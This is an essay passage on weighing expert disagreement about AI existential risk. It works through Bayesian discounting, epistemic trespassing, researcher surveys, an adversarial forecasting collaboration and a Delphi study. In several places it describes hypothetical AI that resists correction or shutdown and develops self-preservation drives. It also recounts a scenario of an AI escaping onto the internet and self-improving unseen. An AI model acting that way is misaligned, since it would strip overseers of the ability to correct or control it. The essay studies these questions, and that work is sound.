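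The first commenter was right, because whether a general AI will resist correction is a separate question from whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the second also depends on how careful developers are. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a general AI will resist correction, and takes the expert's answer as a sign of what developers in general believe. If a general AI will resist correction, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% when developers are worried and 40% when they are complacent. If it won't, there is no catastrophe.

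| | Before asking | After "safe" | After "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right 60% of the time: AI resists correction | 70% | 61% | 78% |
| Expert right 60% of the time: catastrophe | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Expert right 80% of the time: AI resists correction | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| Expert right 80% of the time: catastrophe | 17% | 15% | 18% |

In every row, one answer raises the estimate and the other lowers it, as the rule requires. Reassurance from the less reliable expert lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that AI would resist correction but raises their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Reassurance from the more reliable expert lowers both estimates.

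The commenter added that the same reassurance from a respected researcher in general AI would be far scarier. That is true only if the researcher's influence matters more than their better judgment. Reassurance from the 80% expert would be bad news overall only if complacency among developers made a catastrophe about two and a half times as likely, instead of twice.

### The size of the discount

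As the table shows, how much to discount narrow-AI researchers' opinions depends on how often they would be right about general AI. If the two subjects had nothing in common, a narrow-AI researcher would do no better than chance on a yes-or-no question about general AI, and the reader would have no reason to move from 70%.

Narrow and general AI very likely have something in common, but a reader can be unsure how much of a researcher's skill carries over from one to the other. Suppose there is an even chance that it carries over fully, so that the researcher is right 80% of the time, or not at all, so that the researcher is right 50% of the time. The researcher then says "no" 35% of the time if the claim is true and 65% of the time if it is false. A reader who thought the claim was 70% likely should lower that to about 56% after hearing "no".

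Several researchers who agree can be strong evidence even if each one's opinion deserves little weight. If five researchers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, five "no" answers would lower the reader's confidence from 70% to about 24%. Their combined opinion deserves little weight only to the extent that they tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible for people who learned from the same textbooks and never studied the arguments about general AI.

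### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne describes people who can judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. He calls them epistemic trespassers and thinks we should doubt that they are reliable in the second field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace. Pauling championed large doses of vitamin C, and when medical researchers' studies found that it lacked the benefits he had advertised, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

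A trespasser in Ballantyne's sense lacks either the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Some machine-learning engineers lack the evidence because they have never looked at the experiments in which researchers try to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal. But a safety researcher can trespass too. Someone who argues from first principles that training will produce a power-seeking system is making a claim about training, yet may have trained very few models.

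The comparison with Pauling also has a limit. Medical researchers tested vitamin C on patients, but nobody can yet test an AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything, so there is no established group of experts for the engineer to contradict.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) separates the main questions of a field from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and how leading researchers assess them. Whether a general AI will resist correction is a main question, and perhaps nobody gets such questions right often enough to count as an expert on them. But some people plainly know the arguments and experiments better than others. An expert who can't describe the other side's case has little expertise on the secondary questions, whatever AI systems they have built.

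Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers think, if the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence. The trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. By this they mean taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously, which doesn't require adopting anyone else's conclusion. An engineer who has read the main arguments for danger and can say where they fail could meet this condition and still end at 10%.

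People who lack expertise in a field may not notice that they lack it. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, describe research in which the people who dismissed scientists were overwhelmingly those who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method. People who understood the method, including its limits on what scientists can conclude, trusted scientists more.

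### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other can either judge the issue directly or judge the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that Goldman and those who followed him chose to judge the experts, since experts are by definition much better placed to judge the issue. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A reader could use the same kinds of evidence to judge machine-learning engineers, safety researchers and forecasters on AI.

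Laypeople can seldom check an expert's premises, but they can sometimes see that one expert has answered an objection and the other has not. Engineers often say that people can just switch off an AI that misbehaves. Safety researchers reply that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An engineer who responds to that reply deserves more weight than one who has never heard it. Engineers also ask why a model that learned by predicting text should have goals at all, and a safety researcher ought to have an answer based on how training works. Laypeople have less to examine when forecasters give a probability and a few lines of reasons.

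Agreement among experts is hard to interpret. Machine-learning researchers are by far the largest of these groups, and not all of them are reassuring. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when the research group AI Impacts asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, half said 5% or more. Safety researchers agree with one another more, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Forecasters can often see each other's estimates before giving their own, so their agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems.

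Outsiders usually rely on degrees, prizes and published papers to learn what qualified people think of an expert. These credentials show that an engineer can make systems work or discover why they work. Safety research is a younger field, and its most famous advocates, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, won their prizes for machine learning. Forecasting tournaments score forecasters' probabilities against what happened, so their skill can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion.

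Many engineers work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted AI, so their reassurance is less surprising than a warning would be. But a company's warnings can also be self-interested, since calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power. Safety researchers have their own interests, because a field that studies a danger attracts money only while people believe the danger is real. Scientific American criticised the AI Impacts survey on similar grounds, arguing that the question's wording encouraged alarm and noting the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement with a major focus on AI. Forecasters seem to have the least at stake, but a tournament can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. On the most important question here, they therefore lack the incentive to be honest that they have when predicting elections.

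The last source, a track record, is the easiest for a layperson to use. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens on time. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts predicted the past 18 months of progress better than superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to prefer the AI experts' views on how soon general AI will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to prefer their views on whether a general AI would accept correction, because someone can be good at predicting test scores without knowing what a system will do when people try to shut it down.

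None of the three groups is strongest on all five kinds of evidence, so a reader can learn more by asking each group about the part of the question it knows best. Engineers know more about how training changes a model, and safety researchers know more about whether a proposed method of control has known flaws. Forecasters may know little about either, but they can say how often confident predictions about new technologies have come true.

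### What AI researchers know about the arguments

One way to test the claim that many AI researchers are outsiders on AI risk is to ask them what they have read. Severin Field did something close to this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Around 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. The survey defined general AI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

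Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and answers that tended to go together formed the "tool" and "agent" clusters. People in the tool cluster tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They wanted general AI sooner, and they knew less about safety research. People in the agent cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe and were more likely to work in safety.

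Field also asked how well people knew various terms, and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis about shared sub-goals, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results put that share at 37% or more. The share with little or no familiarity was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 33% even for the alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI to pursue what people want.

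People who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI risk. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

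Knowing about instrumental convergence is only weakly linked to thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About 43% of the respondents had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", which means fitting a model by making its average error on the training data as small as possible, though many of them presumably do this every week. Similarly, 51% of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs, although most didn't know the name of the theory that predicts them. Safety researchers and academics differed only slightly on that statement, averaging 3.7 and 3.4. They differed much more on whether people can always turn the AI off, where safety researchers averaged 1.3 and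 academics 2.9.

If scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, reading them should reduce it. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid near-term progress. The fourth was an ordinary WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that any of the texts had an effect. They liked Russell's excerpt best.

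This result is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large change of mind. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. A sceptic about AI risk could fairly say that the three warnings were weak. One respondent complained that the reading naively extended a trend line, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence.

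The survey also included few safety researchers. They made up 9% of the sample, which is at most ten people, and their averages probably come from just seven, since each is a whole number divided by seven. Most of them came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. In a sample of this size, a few worried people who know all the terms can produce much of a correlation. People who care about AI risk may also have been more willing to answer.

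The main argument against trusting safety researchers is that people who worry about AI would be more likely to know the vocabulary even if the worry were mistaken. Someone who finds the case for danger silly after ten minutes has no reason to learn the term "coherent extrapolated volition". Similarly, the theological knowledge of the religious believers whom Lewis discounted among philosophers of religion doesn't show that atheists merely haven't read enough.

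Safety researchers may also know less about the systems themselves. In Field's survey, they were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, especially the harder ones. Seven or eight people are too few to establish this difference, but the concern is reasonable because an argument about what training will produce can fail because of a technical detail its author doesn't know.

So familiarity with the arguments is a bad way to choose a side, but it is still a good way to decide how much to discount an individual expert's opinion. If the expert at 10% knows the case for instrumental convergence and thinks it fails for systems trained like today's, the reader might treat that "no" as coming from someone who is right 80% of the time. If the expert has never considered it, 60% seems closer. A safety researcher's opinion likewise deserves a larger discount if they can't explain how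 a model is trained.

### When mainstream researchers build general models

The argument on LessWrong took place when few mainstream researchers were trying to build general AI. Now machine-learning researchers at the leading companies train single models that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, using methods that grew out of earlier work on narrow tasks like translation. These researchers can no longer be dismissed as experts on a different subject.

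In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Fortune (2026) points out that the statement is carefully worded. It asks the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down, but not to slow it down now. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of losing control at 5% or at 70%.

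Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving because he thought the company was racing OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Financial interest doesn't easily explain a warning from someone who gives up a job to make it. But a few resignations can't show how common the opinion is, since researchers who are content to stay rarely announce it.

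The more important division may now be between the companies and the universities. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), a study based on 25 interviews, found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that AI could improve itself explosively. Field writes in the newsletter The Attack Surface that believers point to steady growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, to scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it), and to continued progress despite the sceptics. Interviewees reported that lead researchers and chief executives at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly discuss AI that improves itself. People in universities discuss it less often and with more doubt.

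By Ballantyne's test, the company researchers have an advantage on evidence because they can study models that nobody else has seen. The advantage may grow, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. But the researchers may be biased toward expecting rapid progress, because people who believe in it are more likely to join these companies and, once there, often own shares whose value depends on it.

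Building a general model does not make someone an expert on controlling its successors. A frontier company employs many people who design chips, clean data or sell subscriptions, and most of them know no more than an outside academic about whether a model will accept correction. Those who test models for this have direct evidence, but it comes from systems that people can switch off. They still have to extrapolate to systems that might be able to prevent that, and the increase in capability could itself change whether a model accepts correction. The old distinction between narrow and general AI is therefore no longer much use for sorting researchers into fields, but anyone making predictions about more capable systems still has to reason from today's.

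Surveys of the whole field are harder to interpret than statements by insiders because the answers depend so much on the question. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team asked what worried them most about AI, and that an existential threat was not the main answer. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here.

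The same team also asked how fast AI should be built. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents said that developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said that they should. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than rejecting maximum speed, so opinion may have moved a good deal in two years. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different groups of researchers.

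This majority in favour of a slowdown doesn't show that most of them believe AI will resist correction. Someone who gives that claim a 10% chance can sensibly favour a slowdown if the harm would be great enough, and others may want one because of jobs or cyberattacks. But the result weakens one common argument for staying calm, which is that only outsiders and a few campaigners want AI companies to slow down.

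## Finding the premise on which the two sides differ

An engineer may know more than the reader about what AI companies build, but no more about how a very capable system would behave. To learn from her without adopting all her opinions, the reader has to find out which step of the argument for AI risk she rejects, because her overall estimate of the risk doesn't show this.

### One total and three premises

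Suppose a reader puts the chance that people will build a general AI that resists correction at 36%. This claim is broader than the earlier one at 70%, which assumed that developers would build such a system. The reader gets 36% by multiplying three probabilities, each of which assumes that the premises before it are true. The engineer does the same and gets 1.8%.

| Premise | Reader | Engineer |
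|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives | 90% | 90% |
| Developers build it to pursue goals | 80% | 40% |
| It resists correction | 50% | 5% |
| All three | 36% | 1.8% |

Averaging the totals gives about 19%. But suppose the engineer has spent years designing AI products but has never studied whether models accept correction. The reader could then move halfway to her figure on the second premise, to 60%, and keep the other two figures. The total would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%.

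Averaging the totals is correct if one of the two people is right about everything and the reader can't tell which. That could happen if both of the engineer's low figures rest on a single idea, such as that AI will remain a tool that does only what people ask. Averaging the totals is also a sensible fallback for a reader who knows the engineer's total but not her figures for the premises. If each person might be right about a different premise, the reader should average the figures for each premise separately, which gives 60% for the second, 27.5% for the third and about 15% for the total.

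The 27% is right only if the engineer's opinion on the third premise gives the reader no evidence about it. This is a strong assumption, and it matters because the third premise accounts for a factor of ten in the twentyfold difference between the reader's total and hers. If the reader moved even a quarter of the way towards her on that premise, to about 39%, the reader's total would fall from 27% to 21%.

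By the independence principle, the reader's reason for discounting the expert's view on the disputed premise must come from outside the disputed reasoning. The reader could discount it because the expert has never studied the question, but not because 5% seems absurdly low. Without such a rule, a reader may be tempted to give way on whichever premise changes the conclusion least. Adopting the expert's figure outright on the second premise gives 18%, while doing so on the third gives 3.6%.

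### Which premises people dispute in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for disputed premises in nearly 500 long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and their supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

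The models sorted the premises into five types:

- Factual premises describe how things are or have been. Yann LeCun, for example, says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.
- Forecasts describe what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- Causal premises describe what leads to what. LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them.
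- Definitional premises say what something counts as. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine.
- Evaluative premises say what is good or bad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considers it desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun concludes that developers can manage the catastrophic risks through gradual development, while Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. In the models' analysis, the two men's premises conflict on seven points, but four of these conflicts would disappear if they agreed on a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The other two independent disputes are whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic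 failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

This is much more useful than knowing that one is an optimist and the other a pessimist. But their conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer over decades. He could accept that nobody can guarantee an AI will stay safe forever, just as nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, and still think the risk is small. A reader trying to estimate the probability would want to know how likely Yampolskiy thinks a failure is in a given period.

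Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. On average, 40% of the independent disputes in a pair were about causal claims and 26% were about forecasts, though these made up only 29% and 11% of the premises. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disputes. Another 11% of the disputes were about values.

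Arguments about jobs followed a similar pattern, and nearly half of the disputes were over forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance.

If the finding about extinction is right, more evidence could narrow the disagreement, because experiments can test some causal claims and forecasts eventually come true or fail. Such evidence would not narrow a disagreement that was only about whether extinction would be bad.

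The method counts disputes but doesn't measure how much each one matters. In the engineer's case, it would record two disputes without showing that one explains a factor of ten and the other a factor of two. It also covers only what podcast guests said in public, which may differ from what persuaded them, and these guests are not a representative sample of experts. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to add at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated.

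Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the models' later decisions about which disputes were fundamental or what type each one was, and some of those labels are debatable. For example, the models classed the dispute about countermeasures as factual, but LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree only about whether what happened in the past will happen again.

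### Two months of structured argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people to find the source of their disagreement by talking to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

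Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. The other eleven, safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, were concerned about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested some of the concerned participants.

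The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change them. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts who worked on it.

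The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. The arguments themselves therefore account for even less convergence than the small change in the medians.

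If each group had given the other's estimate as much weight as its own, both would have ended at the same number. That number would have been about 13% using a simple average of the starting medians, or about 1.8% using the geometric mean of the odds, and neither group came close to either figure.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. A commenter on the Institute's summary noticed one difference, which concerned how to divide the claim into premises. The concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case included their argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out a concerned participant's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

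The choice of premises can greatly change the estimated risk of extinction. Someone who lists six things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out, and gives each a 50% chance, gets a 1.6% chance of extinction. If they instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same 50% chances, they get a 98.4% chance of extinction. Such a calculation works only if every item on the list is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier items have already happened. For instance, an AI that has deceived its developers and copied itself to other computers is more likely than an ordinary one to get past the next safeguard.

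### Whether the organisers chose people who would not move

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that if careful forecasters spend many hours on a long and complicated argument and remain unpersuaded, the argument is probably not very good. A participant objected that the organisers had chosen these forecasters because they confidently disagreed with it. Failing to convince them is much weaker evidence against the argument than failing to convince forecasters picked at random.

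The first commenter replied that the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had barely moved either, though nobody had selected them for scepticism about AI. This is a reasonable answer, but the sceptics in the 2023 study had already heard some of the arguments in that tournament and remained below 1%. Someone who has properly taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate when they hear it again. The concerned participants had presumably also heard the usual objections, since many of them worked on AI risk.

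The objection applies most strongly to anyone who quotes 0.12% and 20% as the opinions of forecasters and experts in general. The organisers recruited people who put the risk below 1% and people they expected to put it above 10%, so a large gap was part of the design. The study is better evidence about why such people disagree than about how many people hold either view.

Another commenter, who was worried about AI, complained that the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the disasters he expected, because AI systems might take control of the world while the economy kept growing and many people stayed alive. The researchers had also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. So the gap didn't depend on whether a few people would survive, but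 this question doesn't cover a takeover that kills few people.

### Questions that would change their minds

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants forecast 37 of them, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the chance of a catastrophe if the answer was "no".

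The table gives median answers to six of the questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would.

| Question | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe after "yes" / "no" | Sceptics' estimate after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
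| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

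The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find the abilities in the first row. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them. Years of progress without such a result would somewhat reassure the concerned group. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

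Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect to have more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The same rule limits how much a question can narrow the gap between two people. If both give "yes" the same probability, neither one's estimate can change on average, so the gap between them can't shrink on average. The answer can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely "yes" is.

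The researchers illustrate an ideal crux with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement is about whether the growth will happen, so they will nearly agree about extinction once 2030 comes, whatever happens. Nobody in the study found a question like this about AI.

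Some dramatic events turned out to matter little to the disagreement. The median member of either group would not have changed their estimate of the risk because of faster economic growth. AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics, but neither group had expected such news to change its estimate much. People who argue about AI progress to settle a disagreement about AI risk may therefore be arguing about the wrong premise.

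Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each group would take a change of mind by people whose reasoning it trusts as a sign that important new information had appeared. An outsider who wants to conciliate should consider how far members of each group would follow their peers, because eleven people who rely on one another provide less evidence than eleven who reached the same answer independently.

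### A nearer match over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

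Over this longer period, the two groups differ mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, or that AI would take much longer to develop physical abilities than mental ones.

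A reader who puts the risk at 36% and meets one of these sceptics should therefore ask what period the sceptic's estimate covers before moving towards it. If the reader's claim has no deadline and the sceptic's estimate stops at 2100, averaging the two mixes answers to different questions. The thousand-year figures also include outcomes that people could survive and recover from, so they don't show that the two groups nearly agree about extinction.

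### Discussion among experts and in a lecture hall

A Delphi study lets many more people compare their reasons than an adversarial collaboration does. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This can remove disagreements caused by different readings of a definition, and the anonymity makes it harder for famous experts to sway the rest.

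In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey divided AI risk into 24 kinds, including misalignment, cyberattacks and job losses. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional precautions before late 2030, and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective ones.

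Without new precautions, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% with precautions. For misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, precautions lowered the estimate by eight points to 9%.

These numbers are not comparable with the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration, because a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or similarly serious damage to things like democracy. Someone could consistently put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 20% and the chance of extinction at 0.1%. A reader who averaged figures from the two studies would be treating a difference in definitions as a disagreement about risk.

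The study is more useful for finding where experts disagree. Most thought that AI would do substantial harm, but they differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases give some idea of the frequency. Saeri and colleagues also separate disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could settle, from disputes about who is responsible for preventing it, which depend largely on values. Experts agreed most about the extremes, such as which groups were the most vulnerable.

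The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. They answered only about their own specialities, which may have raised the estimates further. They also saw one another's answers, so their final ratings are not 272 independent opinions.

At a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

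The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies were largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
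|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

We would expect roughly this pattern if people count an argument when they first hear it but not when they hear it again. This may also explain why an hour changed newcomers' views when two months hardly changed those of the sceptics in the Institute's study. But the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were just two people, so the survey can't show that expertise makes the case for danger less convincing.

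Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it, which is a reason for caution. Everyone could tell from the book's title which side Soares would take, and people who expect a one-sided speaker to make them more worried should allow for that in advance. The audience may have found the case better than they expected, and since they all heard the same talk, they could all have been surprised in the same direction. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

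No comparison group heard a sceptic speak for the same length of time, and the survey didn't check whether the changes lasted. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and one of the two authors gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their results are good evidence that a talk like this can persuade newcomers, but they don't show whether newcomers should defer to it.

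### When the parties disagree about what counts as evidence

In a deep disagreement, the parties differ over both the claim and what counts as a good reason. The supplement to *Why They Disagree* gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen calls the case for AI-caused extinction unfalsifiable speculation because he thinks it makes no testable predictions. Yudkowsky describes a sequence of events in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes onto the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. He offers this as a coherent account of what could happen, but someone who wants a theory to pass a test before taking it seriously will consider it only a story.

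Koçak and colleagues admit that their five types of premise don't distinguish disputes about AI from disputes about what counts as a good reason. They found that people mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, but some of those disagreements may therefore be deeper than they appear. Two people can give different forecasts because one trusts a chain of theoretical reasoning that the other ignores.

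Rosenberg and colleagues found this kind of difference between their two groups. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Both groups also appealed to history, but the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

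Two standards of evidence are hard to average, but a reader can treat trust in a kind of argument as one more premise and give it a probability. Suppose two people would both put the risk at 36% if long theoretical arguments are a good guide to AI, and at 2% if they are not. The one who is 80% confident in such arguments should then put the risk at about 29%, and the one who is 10% confident should put it at about 5%. If they meet halfway on that premise, at 45%, both should put the risk at about 17%.

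The two sides still need a reason to meet halfway, and each may judge the other's standard by their own. Ann and Beth face the same difficulty in Elga's example about abortion. The two sides can make some progress by looking at cases outside the dispute. They could check how often multi-step arguments about earlier technologies turned out to be right, and how often people who dismissed such arguments for lack of evidence turned out to be wrong.

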